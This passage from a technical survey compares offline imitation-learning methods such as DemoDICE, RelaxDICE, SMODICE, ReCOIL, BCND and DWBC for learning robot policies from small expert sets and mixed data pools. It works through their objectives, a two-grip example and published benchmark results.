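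The flow condition sets one equation for each state, and ν(s) is the Lagrange multiplier for the equation at state s. It weights any difference between the flow into s and the flow out of it. For any given ν, a formula gives the best d directly, so only the search over ν remains. That search is convex, so every local minimum is a global one when ν can take any value in each state. The policy does not appear in step 2, so it does not have to train against ν as it does in ValueDICE.

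ν acts as a value function. A transition can earn a high weight because it looks like the expert's or because it leads to states where expert-like behaviour follows. With unlimited data and α = 0, this second route would add nothing. The weights d_E/d_U would already satisfy the flow condition, and ν would be the same in every state. It matters when the expert set is small, because no policy can exactly reproduce the frequencies in one recorded trajectory, and ν shifts the weights towards frequencies that some policy can produce.

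Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that this correction is large on some tasks. They compared DemoDICE with behaviour cloning on the same pool, weighted by the estimated ratio d_E/d_U and without a value function. On Hopper, the simpler method scored below 3 on every pool, while DemoDICE scored between 31 and 71. On Ant, the gap was smaller, and the simpler method did better on the poorest pool.

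Expert data hidden in the pool are not a problem for DemoDICE at the population level. The derivation uses the ratio d_E/d_U, where d_U covers the whole pool, including the hidden expert data, because multiplying d_U by this ratio gives d_E. The method therefore needs no estimate of κ. With few samples, memorisation can still produce false negatives, as in ORIL.

Like ValueDICE, DemoDICE estimates the average inside its exponential from a single next state. Yu and colleagues found this good enough on the standard simulated robots. They also penalise steep changes in the discriminator and in ν, because the exponential can otherwise make training unstable.

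### How far the pool pulls the learner

In a task with one state, the flow condition only requires the probabilities to add up to 1. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives (1 + α) log d = log d_E + α log d_U + constant, so

d ∝ d_E^{1/(1+α)} · d_U^{α/(1+α)}

This is a weighted geometric mean of the expert and the pool. The table shows how often the learner chooses the good grip in the two-action example, where the expert does so 95% of the time. The last column uses the same two demonstrators but lowers the expert's share of the pool, so that only 9.5% of the pool's grips are good.

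| α | Good grip, κ = 1/6 | Good grip, κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

At α = 1 and κ = 1/6, the weights are the square roots of the density ratios, 2.18 for the good grip and 0.25 for the bad one. Multiplying them by the grips' shares of the pool, 0.20 and 0.80, gives 0.436 and 0.20, so the good grip gets 69% of the total. Above α = 2.1, the learner would choose the bad grip more often than the good one. At the usual α = 0.05, however, the bias is about one percentage point and hardly grows as the pool gets worse.

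A similar limit applies to longer tasks. The expert's own behaviour is one of the options open to the learner, and its objective value is α·KL(d_E‖d_U). Every pair is at least κ times as common in the pool as in the expert's data, so KL(d_E‖d_U) is at most log(1/κ). The optimum can't be worse than this, and therefore

KL(d‖d_E) ≤ α log(1/κ)

With α = 0.05, the divergence from the expert is at most 0.09 for κ = 1/6 and 0.15 for κ = 0.05, so the bound rises slowly as the expert share shrinks. Even a small divergence can be serious, though, where one wrong step makes a robot fall.

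The bias also depends on how consistent the expert is. A geometric mean gives zero probability to any action that the expert never takes, whereas the ordinary average that GAIL copies from a mixed pool includes such actions. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, then with unlimited data only the expert's own policy has a finite DemoDICE objective, whatever α is. The bad grip becomes more likely in the example only because the expert uses it 5% of the time. In practice, a trained discriminator never assigns a ratio of exactly zero, so poor actions keep some weight and the pool can bias the policy even towards actions that the expert would never take.

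### SMODICE

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, apply the same approach when the expert's actions are unknown. Their method, SMODICE, tries to match how often the expert visits each state. It minimises an upper bound on KL(d_π(s)‖d_E(s)):

E_{d_π}[log(d_U(s)/d_E(s))] + KL(d_π(s, a)‖d_U(s, a))

The bound requires the pool to contain every state the expert visits. Like DemoDICE, SMODICE gets a pseudo-reward from a discriminator, turns it into weights with a value function, and produces the policy by weighted cloning. It finishes each step before starting the next. Because SMODICE compares only states, the expert can have a different body from the learner. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the expert moves diagonally across a grid, while the learner can move only horizontally or vertically.

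The bound exceeds the real target by the average of KL(π(·|s)‖π_U(·|s)) over the learner's states, where π_U(a|s) is the share of action a among the pool's actions in state s. SMODICE therefore also pulls the learner's actions towards the pool's, and its objective has no α to weaken the pull. Suppose each grip in the two-action example leads to its own state, where the arm then remains. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_E^γ · π_U^{1−γ}. The learner chooses the good grip 94.8% of the time with γ = 0.99, almost as often as the expert, but only 69% of the time with γ = 0.5. The pull is weak when the effects of an action last, because the states it leads to then dominate the comparison.

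### RelaxDICE's one-sided penalty

Yu and colleagues argue that DemoDICE's penalty asks for too much. To stay within the data, a learner only has to avoid behaviour that is very rare in the pool. It does not have to reproduce the pool's frequencies. RelaxDICE therefore replaces KL(d‖d_U) with the average over the pool of a function of the ratio u = d/d_U:

- if u < β: f′(β)·(u − 1)
- if u ≥ β: f(u) + C

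Here f(u) = u log u, β is a bound greater than 1, and the constant C makes the two pieces meet. Below β the function is a straight line. The ratio u averages 1 over the pool, so if it stays below β everywhere, the line averages zero and there is no penalty. With β = 5, for example, there is no penalty if the arm uses each grip less than five times as often as the pool does.

Proposition 1 in the RelaxDICE paper justifies the change. It assumes that d_U is positive for every state-action pair, and that the occupancy measure of the optimal policy, d*, satisfies d*/d_U ≤ B everywhere for some constant B. If d_U differs from d*, then for any strictly convex f and β = B, d* does not minimise the ordinary divergence D_f(d‖d_U) but is one of the minimisers of the relaxed divergence.

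The proposition concerns only the penalty, without the KL(d‖d_E) term. The ordinary divergence is smallest when the learner copies the pool, so the result for it is unsurprising and does not show how far DemoDICE's full objective moves the learner. The relaxed penalty also cannot find the optimal policy on its own, because it is zero when the learner copies the pool too.

However, if d_E/d_U never exceeds β, both terms of the full objective are zero at d = d_E. Neither term can be negative, so matching the expert is optimal for every α. A pool with expert share κ has d_E/d_U ≤ 1/κ, so β = 1/κ is always large enough. In the two-action example, β = 4.75 is sufficient.

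RelaxDICE sets β without needing κ, using a running average of the largest estimated density ratio in each training batch. An estimate that is too low does limited damage. In the two-action example with α = 1 and β = 2, the learner chooses the good grip 89% of the time, compared with 69% under DemoDICE. If the discriminator memorises the expert set, its ratios can become far too large, which raises β so much that the penalty no longer restrains the learner.

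The two methods differ in their closed-form weights. DemoDICE divides A by 1 + α for every transition, which brings the weights of good and bad transitions closer together. RelaxDICE does this only for transitions whose weight exceeds β, and otherwise leaves A unchanged apart from a constant. RelaxDICE approaches DemoDICE as β goes to zero.

### Results on 22 datasets

Yu and colleagues tested four walking robots with four pools each, and two tasks for a simulated hand with three pools each. Each robot's pools contain the same number of random transitions but progressively fewer expert ones. The nominal expert-to-random ratios run from 0.2 to 0.05, but the transition counts in the appendix match them only on HalfCheetah; on Hopper the ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.09. Scores are on the usual scale and averaged over five runs.

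| Robot | Expert transitions in pool | Random transitions in pool | κ | DemoDICE | RelaxDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 14,000 | 22,000 | 0.39 | 70.9 | 74.6 |
| Hopper | 10,000 | 22,000 | 0.31 | 54.4 | 64.2 |
| Hopper | 5,000 | 22,000 | 0.19 | 31.4 | 36.2 |
| Hopper | 2,000 | 22,000 | 0.08 | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 58.6 | 59.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 150,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
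| HalfCheetah | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 32.9 | 35.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 10.5 | 13.3 |
| Walker2d | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.33 | 98.8 | 92.6 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.20 | 42.1 | 69.7 |
| Walker2d | 3,000 | 20,000 | 0.13 | 23.4 | 41.9 |
| Walker2d | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.09 | 39.8 | 26.3 |
| Ant | 30,000 | 180,000 | 0.14 | 77.9 | 91.9 |
| Ant | 20,000 | 180,000 | 0.10 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
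| Ant | 10,000 | 180,000 | 0.05 | 49.9 | 58.7 |
| Ant | 5,000 | 180,000 | 0.03 | −5.3 | 43.2 |

RelaxDICE beat DemoDICE in 20 of the 22 settings, including all six with the simulated hand. It averaged 48.4, compared with 40.3 for DemoDICE, but the median gain was below 5 points, and the last Ant pool accounts for more than a quarter of the total difference. DemoDICE scored −5.3 there, with a 95% confidence interval of ±41.4, so its runs must have varied widely.

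DemoDICE did better on the best and worst Walker2d pools, but on the worst pool both methods have intervals of about ±20 points, which overlap widely. DemoDICE also scored higher with 2,000 expert transitions than with 3,000, which suggests that chance plays a large part in these rows.

Yu and colleagues also tested a variant, RelaxDICE-DRC, which keeps the learner near the pool after reweighting it to resemble the expert. This variant had the highest score in 18 settings, but they chose its α and β separately for each dataset, while plain RelaxDICE used α = 0.2 throughout and DemoDICE α = 0.05. They calculated their headline gain of over 30% from the better of the two new methods in each setting. Plain RelaxDICE's average is 20% above DemoDICE's.

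The clearest evidence that the pull towards the pool does harm comes from varying α. When Yu and colleagues raised α from 0.05 to 0.5 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, using all four pools, DemoDICE's performance dropped significantly while RelaxDICE's stayed roughly flat. The two-action example likewise has almost no bias at 0.05 and a substantial one at 0.5. RelaxDICE's lower sensitivity to α makes it easier to use, because choosing α well normally requires testing policies in the environment.

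### Why scores still fall when the bias is gone

On Hopper, DemoDICE falls from 70.9 to 34.9 and RelaxDICE from 74.6 to 38.7, a loss of about 36 points each. If DemoDICE's penalty caused most of its decline, RelaxDICE should have declined much less. The calculation for α = 0.05 also makes a large effect from the penalty unlikely.

A simpler explanation is that there is less expert behaviour to copy. The best Hopper pool contains 14,000 expert transitions, or about fourteen full trajectories. The worst contains only two full trajectories, and no choice of penalty can replace the missing twelve. The experiment therefore changes both the amount of expert data and its share of the pool. Yu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the share, which they could have done by keeping all 14,000 expert transitions and adding about 154,000 random ones to lower κ to 0.08.

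A shortage of expert transitions is a less convincing explanation on HalfCheetah. Its worst pool still contains 50,000 of them, 25 times as many as Hopper's, yet both methods score below 14. The discriminator may be failing to identify the expert transitions because it has only one example trajectory to learn from. Suppose it gives each random transition 1/20 of the weight of an expert one. With five random transitions for every expert one, random behaviour receives a fifth of the total weight, and with twenty it receives half. This error comes from the estimated ratio, so changing the penalty does not remove it.

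### The objective in 2026

*DexDICE* tests the effect of staying close to suboptimal data in a different setting, with a few fast demonstrations that may be unsafe and a few safe ones that may be slow. Its two DemoDICE baselines match the fast expert while staying close to the safe demonstrations, so the penalty uses the safe set's distribution instead of d_U. DemoDICE-S clones only the safe demonstrations, and DemoDICE-U clones the whole unlabelled pool. DexDICE itself replaces the penalty with a constraint that keeps the learner within the region the safe demonstrations cover. Like RelaxDICE, it restricts where the learner may go without making it match how often the demonstrations go there.

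The comparison covers 38 simulated tasks, each with a safety limit.

| Method | Tasks within the safety limit | Tasks with the highest return among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 |
| DemoDICE-S | 32 | 9 |
| DemoDICE-U | 12 | 5 |

*DexDICE* attributes its advantage to the bias that comes from matching the safe demonstrations. DemoDICE-S fits this explanation, because it was as safe as DexDICE but had a lower average return in all three groups of tasks. DemoDICE-U had higher average returns than DexDICE in every group but broke the safety limit, which does not fit the explanation, because the safe demonstrations seem to have influenced it too little.

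A test with a real wheeled robot supports the same conclusion. A policy cloned from the safe demonstrations took 36.0 seconds to reach the goal, while DemoDICE-U took 15.9 seconds and DexDICE 16.9, so there was no sign that the penalty slowed DemoDICE-U down. DemoDICE-U reached the goal in eight of ten trials and DexDICE in all ten, a difference that could be due to chance with so few trials. DemoDICE-U spent 0.69% of its time too close to an obstacle, and DexDICE spent none.

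*DexDICE* also notes a gap between the theory and the finished policy. The constraint applies to the weights, but the cloned policy samples its actions from a Gaussian, which gives some probability to every action. The same is true of DemoDICE and RelaxDICE when they use a Gaussian policy. Their penalties limit which recorded actions the policy learns from, but cannot guarantee that it never takes other actions.

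Chu and colleagues keep DemoDICE's objective and address the shortage of expert data. Their method, AdaptDICE, is for target robots with as few as one expert trajectory, when more data exist for a different robot or simulator. It learns a mapping between the two and averages the DemoDICE weights from both, relying more on whichever source currently has the smaller estimated error. They report consistent gains over their baselines on simulated walking robots and robot arms. Because the penalty remains in place, these gains do not test the bias, but AdaptDICE does add expert knowledge, which the poorest Hopper pools lack.

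*Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* changes the objective. It argues that existing DICE methods either require strict coverage or add a penalty that limits performance. Its method, ReDICE, compares mixtures of expert and suboptimal data, which keeps the expert as the target and removes the coverage requirement. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, especially when expert data are scarce.

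## ReCOIL: comparing mixtures instead of training a discriminator

DemoDICE and SMODICE both rely on a discriminator to estimate the density ratio between the expert and the pool. The ratio is undefined wherever the expert does something that the pool does not contain. Sikchi and colleagues designed ReCOIL (relaxed coverage for off-policy imitation learning) to avoid this problem. It mixes the pool into both the expert's distribution and the learner's, then trains the learner to reduce the difference between the two mixtures.

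### Why earlier methods need coverage

To match the expert using stored data, the earlier methods split the divergence in two:

KL(d‖d_E) = E_d[log(d_U/d_E)] + KL(d‖d_U)

As in DemoDICE, the first term supplies the pseudo-reward log(d_E/d_U) and the second keeps the learner's distribution close to the pool's. Both terms contain d_U, so the pool must include every state-action pair the expert visits.

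Suppose the expert in the two-action example sometimes uses a third grip, from above, which nobody in the pool has tried.

| Grip | Expert | Pool | d_E/d_U | Pseudo-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.85 | 0.20 | 4.25 | 1.45 |
| Corner | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0625 | −2.77 |
| From above | 0.10 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

In theory, the infinite reward for the new grip cancels against an infinite penalty for leaving the pool, but a program cannot compute this. It estimates the penalty from pool samples, none of which shows the grip, and the discriminator can keep lowering its loss by raising its output for the grip. The estimated reward then depends mostly on when training stops.

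The weighted cloning in DemoDICE and SMODICE also cannot add a grip that the pool lacks. The closest match to the expert within the pool uses the square grip 94.4% of the time and the corner grip 5.6%. This does little harm here because the square grip also works. But if the missing action were opening the gripper, the arm would never succeed.

Sikchi and colleagues also object to the discriminator itself, because density ratios are hard to estimate from few samples and reinforcement learning adds up the errors. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward error of 0.1 per step changes the return by 10.

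Adding the expert set to the pool supplies the missing pairs. *DexDICE* still assumes coverage, and its experiments meet this assumption by including both sets of demonstrations in the unlabelled data. Even then, the ratio is not easy to estimate. If the expert set is one trajectory of 1,000 steps in a pool of a million, a discriminator that memorises it can assign those steps a ratio of about 1,000 and all other expert-quality steps a ratio near zero.

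### The objective and its dual

ReCOIL minimises

D_f(βd_π + (1 − β)d_U ‖ βd_E + (1 − β)d_U)

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. D_f(p‖q) is the average of f(p/q) over samples from q, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the KL divergence, and f(x) = (x − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. As in ValueDICE, the optimum is d_π = d_E whatever the pool contains. A grip missing from the pool still has probability βd_E in the expert's mixture, which avoids the division by zero.

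Stored data contain no samples from d_π, so ReCOIL solves the dual problem. The derivation attaches a multiplier Q(s, a) to the flow condition for each state-action pair. Write y = γE[Q(s′, a′)] − Q(s, a), where the current policy chooses a′. Adding and subtracting the pool's average of y turns the average over d_π into an average over the learner's whole mixture. For any given Q, the best mixture then has a known formula, which involves the convex conjugate f*(y) = max_x [xy − f(x)]. The result is

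max_π min_Q β(1 − γ) E_{s_0∼p_0, a_0∼π}[Q(s_0, a_0)] + E_mix[f*(y)] − (1 − β) E_{d_U}[y]

where E_mix is the average over βd_E + (1 − β)d_U. Stored data are enough to estimate every term.

ReCOIL doesn't train a separate classifier, but Q still contains a ratio. For a fixed policy, the derivative of f* at the optimal y equals the learner's mixture divided by the expert's. Sikchi and colleagues used this ratio to recover the visit frequencies of a known policy in a task with one start state and five end states. ReCOIL recovered them exactly, while a modified SMODICE did not. They attribute SMODICE's error to states that the expert never visits, where its pseudo-reward is undefined. The missing grip is the reverse case, so the test provides little evidence about expert behaviour absent from the pool.

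With the χ² divergence, f*(y) = y + y²/4, and the objective that Sikchi and colleagues use becomes

max_π min_Q β(E_{s∼d_U, a∼π}[Q(s, a)] − E_{d_E}[Q(s, a)]) + ¼ E_mix[(γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²]

In the theorem, the first average gives weight 1 − γ to starting states and weight γ to the states that follow expert transitions. The simplified version averages only over pool states. With γ = 0.99, the theorem would give pool states only 1% of the weight, even if every pool state counted as a starting state.

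In the grip example with γ = 0 and β = 0.5, if the learner currently copies the pool, the best Q is (d_E − d_π) divided by the expert's mixture. This gives 1.24 for the square grip, −1.76 for the corner grip and 2.00 for the grip from above. All three scores are finite, and they become zero once the learner matches the expert. Expert data hidden in the pool change only the denominator, so they can shrink a score but not reverse its sign.

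### The training loop

In practice, ReCOIL trains Q, a state value V and a policy, repeating three updates:

1. Lower Q for the policy's actions in pool states, raise it for expert pairs, and keep Q(s, a) close to γV(s′) on both datasets.
2. Fit V by minimising E_mix[e^t − t], where t = (Q − V)/τ. This makes V(s) a soft maximum of Q over the recorded actions, and a smaller τ brings it closer to the true maximum.
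3. Clone the expert set and the pool together, giving each transition the weight exp(α(Q − V)).

Training therefore raises Q for the expert's behaviour and lowers it for the learner's behaviour in pool states. Because Q(s, a) must stay close to γV(s′), high scores spread back to earlier actions, so a poor action in the pool can still score well if it leads back to the expert's path. Sikchi and colleagues argue that this teaches the policy to recover from mistakes. In their tests with a simulated hand, the policy trained with SMODICE nearly imitated the expert but gripped the hammer too loosely or reached slightly to one side of a ball, and could not recover.

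The loop is unstable because nothing stops Q from growing on expert data. Sikchi and colleagues solve this by pulling expert scores towards a fixed target of 200. As a result, the scores no longer become equal at the optimum, and they rise with d_E/d_U. In the same one-step example, a learner that already matches the expert gets scores of about 89 for the square grip, 11 for the corner grip and 100 for the grip from above. The Q function in the code thus behaves much like a bounded discriminator and, like ORIL's reward, favours actions that are more common in the expert data than in the pool.

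### How it differs from ValueDICE

ValueDICE (Kostrikov et al.) already mixed the same data into both sides of the comparison, with β = 0.9 in this notation. ReCOIL differs in how it optimises that comparison.

| | ValueDICE | ReCOIL |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | KL, with a logarithm of an average exponential | Any f-divergence; χ² in practice, with squared errors |
| Value update | Differentiates through the next state's value | Holds the next state's value fixed |
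| Next action | Sampled from the current policy | Soft maximum over recorded actions |
| Policy | Trained directly to improve its value | Weighted cloning of recorded actions |

These changes remove both gradient biases the SoftDICE paper criticised. The squared error involves no logarithm of a batch average. Its gradient is also linear in the next state's value when that value is held fixed, so using a single sampled next state adds no bias. Weighted cloning keeps the policy close to recorded actions, whereas ValueDICE can drift to actions that aren't in the data.

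As in ValueDICE, a large share of pool data makes small mistakes hard to detect, because the χ² loss from them also scales with β².

### Results with few expert demonstrations

In the hardest tests with walking robots, Sikchi and colleagues gave each method one labelled expert trajectory and a pool of random or medium data mixed with only 30 expert trajectories (κ ≈ 0.03). The table shows normalised scores averaged over seven runs. It also includes two kitchen tasks, in which a robot arm must complete several household actions.

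| Pool | Task | BC on all data | BC on the expert set | SMODICE | ReCOIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random + 30 | Hopper | 3.0 | 4.8 | 60.1 | 97.9 | 111.3 |
| Random + 30 | HalfCheetah | 2.2 | −0.9 | 2.3 | 76.9 | 88.8 |
| Random + 30 | Walker2d | 0.7 | 1.0 | 107.2 | 83.2 | 106.9 |
| Random + 30 | Ant | 35.4 | 0.9 | −6.1 | 67.1 | 130.8 |
| Medium + 30 | Hopper | 46.9 | 7.4 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 111.3 |
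| Medium + 30 | HalfCheetah | 42.2 | −1.2 | 46.5 | 76.0 | 88.8 |
| Medium + 30 | Walker2d | 70.4 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 91.3 | 106.9 |
| Medium + 30 | Ant | 81.6 | −10.5 | 81.5 | 110.4 | 130.8 |
| Partial + expert | Kitchen | 45.5 | 2.5 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 75.0 |
| Mixed + expert | Kitchen | 42.1 | 2.2 | 42.5 | 52.0 | 75.0 |

The number of expert trajectories makes a large difference on the random pools. With 200, SMODICE and ReCOIL scored about the same, averaging 103.6 and 104.3 over the four robots. With 30, SMODICE fell to 40.9 and ReCOIL to 81.3. On the medium pools, SMODICE did poorly even with 200 expert trajectories. It averaged 54.2, below the 67.5 from cloning all the data, while ReCOIL averaged 99.6.

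ReCOIL's largest gains came on four simulated hand tasks, where each pool combined 30 expert trajectories with data from policies cloned from human demonstrations. ReCOIL scored between 67 and 103 on these tasks, while SMODICE never exceeded 2. A second set of pools combined expert data with the human demonstrations themselves. ReCOIL did well there too, but cloning the whole pool scored between 81 and 123, which suggests most of that data was good.

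ReCOIL was not the best method on every task. SMODICE beat it by 24 points on Walker2d with random data. On Hopper with medium data, ReCOIL gained only 3 points over behaviour cloning on all the data, while RCE, which learns from examples of success by recursive classification, scored 66.2.

These experiments do not isolate the coverage problem. Every pool contains some expert behaviour, so the coverage condition would hold with unlimited data. The difficulty is sample size, because the pools contain few examples of that behaviour. The comparison with SMODICE also changes the objective, the value updates and the use of a discriminator all at once. Sikchi and colleagues tuned one of ReCOIL's parameters for each environment but used the published settings for the baselines. They left out DemoDICE and ValueDICE because earlier papers had ranked other baselines above them.

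### Can it learn from arbitrary data?

Sikchi and colleagues describe ReCOIL as learning from arbitrary data, but their own guarantee is narrower. It compares the learned policy with the best policy that spends at least a fraction 1 − δ of its time on state-action pairs found in either the expert data or the pool. The shortfall in return is at most

4/(1 − γ) · √(2δR_max/m)

where R_max is the largest pseudo-reward and m measures how sharply curved the objective is. ReCOIL therefore replaces the requirement that the pool cover the expert with a requirement that the expert set and the pool together cover a good policy. The bound also weakens quickly. With γ = 0.99 and both R_max and m equal to 1, spending 1% of the time outside the data allows a shortfall of 57, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 100.

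The proof applies to a variant that learns only a state value, and it assumes β is close to 1, where the pool has almost no weight in either mixture. It also assumes the optimisation keeps the policy within the data, which the practical algorithm encourages but does not guarantee. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled demonstrations must also be good, so ReCOIL does not help when there is only a mixed pool and no clean expert set.

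Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, tested ReCOIL on a navigation task with two prescribed routes to a goal. They combined 10, 25 or 50 human demonstrations of the correct route with 50 poor demonstrations that circled the goal and never reached it. The poor demonstrations often passed through the central corridor used by one route, but rarely followed the other route along the edges. ReCOIL reached the goal more often than DemoDICE and the other baselines, especially on the central route, but still strayed into forbidden areas. All the methods did worse on the edge route. Poole and Lee attribute this to the lack of relevant behaviour in the poor demonstrations, although the edge route may also be harder.

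Other researchers have found ReCOIL weaker than the original results suggest. Yan and colleagues report that their method, which trains a discriminator, beat ReCOIL on three of its own types of pool. Two years later, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, ran the official code for SMODICE and ReCOIL on pools with 30 expert trajectories.

| Pool | Robot | SMODICE, original | SMODICE, rerun | ReCOIL, original | ReCOIL, rerun |
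|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random + 30 | Hopper | 60.1 | 56.4 | 97.9 | 81.0 |
| Random + 30 | HalfCheetah | 2.3 | 4.6 | 76.9 | 2.0 |
| Random + 30 | Walker2d | 107.2 | 106.6 | 83.2 | 29.8 |
| Random + 30 | Ant | −6.1 | 4.6 | 67.1 | 56.2 |
| Medium + 30 | Hopper | 47.6 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 46.1 |
| Medium + 30 | HalfCheetah | 46.5 | 42.4 | 76.0 | 42.5 |
| Medium + 30 | Walker2d | 6.0 | 6.0 | 91.3 | 72.1 |
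| Medium + 30 | Ant | 81.5 | 88.5 | 110.4 | 100.8 |

SMODICE's scores agree to within 11 points, so the pools are probably almost identical. ReCOIL's average fell from 81.6 to 53.8, and on HalfCheetah it did no better than cloning the whole pool. One possible reason is that Sikchi and colleagues tuned ReCOIL for each environment.

The hand tasks are harder to compare, because Hoang and colleagues used 100 expert trajectories in each pool and their scores for cloning the human pools are far below the original ones. ReCOIL still scored between 72 and 113 on those pools, while SMODICE scored below 2. ReCOIL scored 48.8 and 50.6 on the two kitchen tasks.

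Over all 18 datasets, ReCOIL averaged 56.6 and SMODICE averaged 21.2. A version of ContraDICE, the method Hoang and colleagues propose, averaged 78.8 with the same data. This version uses a discriminator but adds the expert set to the pool before estimating the ratio, and its value updates resemble ReCOIL's.

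## DWBC and ISW-BC: copying unlabelled actions according to estimated quality

DemoDICE and ReCOIL both finish by cloning recorded actions with unequal weights, but they need a value function to compute those weights. A simpler group of methods estimates the quality of each recorded action directly and gives it more or less weight in cloning based on that estimate. Training then resembles ordinary supervised learning, because these methods don't have to estimate future rewards.

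### One formula, different weights

Weighted behaviour cloning minimises

E_D[−w(s, a) log π(a|s)]

where D is the stored data and w(s, a) is the weight on a transition. Xu and colleagues use this formula to compare several methods that look quite different:

| Method | Weight on a transition |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 1 |
| ORIL | 1 if the critic rates the recorded action above the policy's own choice, otherwise 0 |
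| BCND | The probability that an earlier cloned policy gives to the action |
| DWBC | 1/(1 − c) in the pool, and a separate formula for the expert set |

ISW-BC, a later method, uses c/(1 − c). As before, c is the discriminator's output.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the result is

π(a|s) = w(s, a) d(s, a) / Σ_a′ w(s, a′) d(s, a′)

where d is the occupancy measure of the stored data. Doubling every weight in a state changes nothing, so only the ratios between the weights of actions in the same state matter. If a state has just one recorded action, the policy copies it however small its weight, unless the weight is exactly zero. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so in practice the weights also affect which states it fits most closely.

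### BCND: weighting by an earlier policy

*Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) introduces BCND, which learns from a single pool with no clean expert set. The method assumes that the demonstrator usually acts well but sometimes makes mistakes. It clones the whole pool, then clones it again with each action weighted by its probability under the first policy. Sasaki and Yamashina run five rounds and average five policies in each, so BCND takes about 25 times as much computation as ordinary cloning.

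If an action makes up a share p of the pool's actions in some state, BCND's first policy chooses it with probability p. The second policy's probabilities are proportional to p², and the fifth's to p⁵, so each policy favours common actions more than the last. WGAIL also favours common actions, but not repeatedly. If 60% of the grips in a pool are good, the fifth policy chooses a good one 88% of the time. In the two-action pool, where only 20% of the actions are good, it chooses a good one 0.1% of the time.

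Xu and colleagues say that BCND needs expert data to be the majority, which is true when the mistakes are all alike, as in the two-action pool. When mistakes vary, the expert's action only has to be more common than any other single action. In one test, Sasaki and Yamashina combined 20 sets of demonstrations in which between 5% and 100% of the actions were uniformly random, so slightly more than half of all the actions were random. BCND still scored 1.06 on Ant, 1.09 on HalfCheetah and 1.00 on Hopper, where 1 is the expert's return. GAIL stayed close to zero on the same data. BCND did worse in other tests where every mistake was the same action.

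Averaging several policies accounts for part of BCND's advantage. In an ablation on four robots, a single cloned policy scored 0.20 on average and an ensemble of five scored 0.44. With BCND's weights, a single policy scored 0.37 and an ensemble of five scored 0.75.

### DWBC: a discriminator that sees the policy

DWBC (discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning) uses a clean expert set and an unlabelled pool. Its discriminator has the same PU loss as ORIL's, with κ̂ = 0.5, but also takes log π(a|s) as an input, which is the log-probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action.

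Xu and colleagues explain the extra input with an example. Suppose the expert set contains only the ends of expert trajectories, while the pool contains the beginnings of expert trajectories mixed with poor behaviour. Every pool state then looks unlike the expert set, which makes it hard for the discriminator to separate good transitions from bad ones. The policy's action probabilities provide another clue, because a good policy would give high probability to the expert's actions. However, a policy trained only on the ends of trajectories may not have learned how to act at the beginning, so its probabilities are least reliable for the states that are hardest to classify without them.

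For a fixed policy, log π(a|s) depends only on s and a, which the discriminator already receives. The extra input therefore adds no information and doesn't change the best output at the population level. It can help only by making the right boundary easier to learn from limited data.

Xu and colleagues derive the policy's weights from an adversarial argument. They train the policy partly to increase the discriminator's loss, so that the discriminator learns to handle harder cases. By the chain rule, the derivative of this loss with respect to log π on a transition is its derivative with respect to c times the derivative of c with respect to log π. They treat the second factor as unknown and drop it. The first is 1/(1 − c) for a pool transition and −κ̂/(c(1 − c)) for an expert one.

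On its own, this would make the policy copy the pool and avoid the expert's actions. DWBC therefore adds ordinary cloning of the expert set with a weight of α, which gives

- pool transitions: w = 1/(1 − c)
- expert transitions: w = α − κ̂/(c(1 − c))

Xu and colleagues set α to 7.5 and clip c to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. They describe α as any number of at least 1, but with κ̂ = 0.5 it must exceed 5.56 to keep every expert weight positive. With α = 1, every expert weight would be negative, and training would push the policy away from the expert's actions.

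| Discriminator output c | Pool weight | Expert weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 1.94 |

Every pool transition has a weight of at least 1.11, however low the discriminator scores it. Removing the clipping would lower this minimum only to 1, because c cannot be negative. The clipped weights differ by at most a factor of nine, so bad actions can still outweigh good ones when the pool has more than nine bad actions for every good one.

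### DWBC in the two-action example

With unlimited data and the correct κ̂ of 1/6, the discriminator outputs 0.79 for the good grip and 0.01 for the bad one. Clipping raises the second output to 0.1. The pool weights are then 4.8 and 1.11, and multiplying them by the grips' shares of the pool gives

- good: 0.20 × 4.8 = 0.96
- bad: 0.80 × 1.11 = 0.89

From the pool term alone, the arm would learn to choose the good grip only 52% of the time, because the good grip has 4.3 times the weight of the bad one but the bad one is four times as common.

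Cloning the expert set makes up much of the difference. DWBC averages each term over its own dataset, so even a small expert set has a large influence. The weights in the expert term are 6.49 for the good grip and 5.65 for the bad one. Multiplied by the expert's frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05, they add 6.17 to the good total and 0.28 to the bad, which raises the good grip's share to 86%.

| κ̂ | Good grip, pool term alone | Good grip, both terms |
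|---|---|---|
| 1/6, the true share | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 0.5, the published setting | 0.69 | 0.80 |

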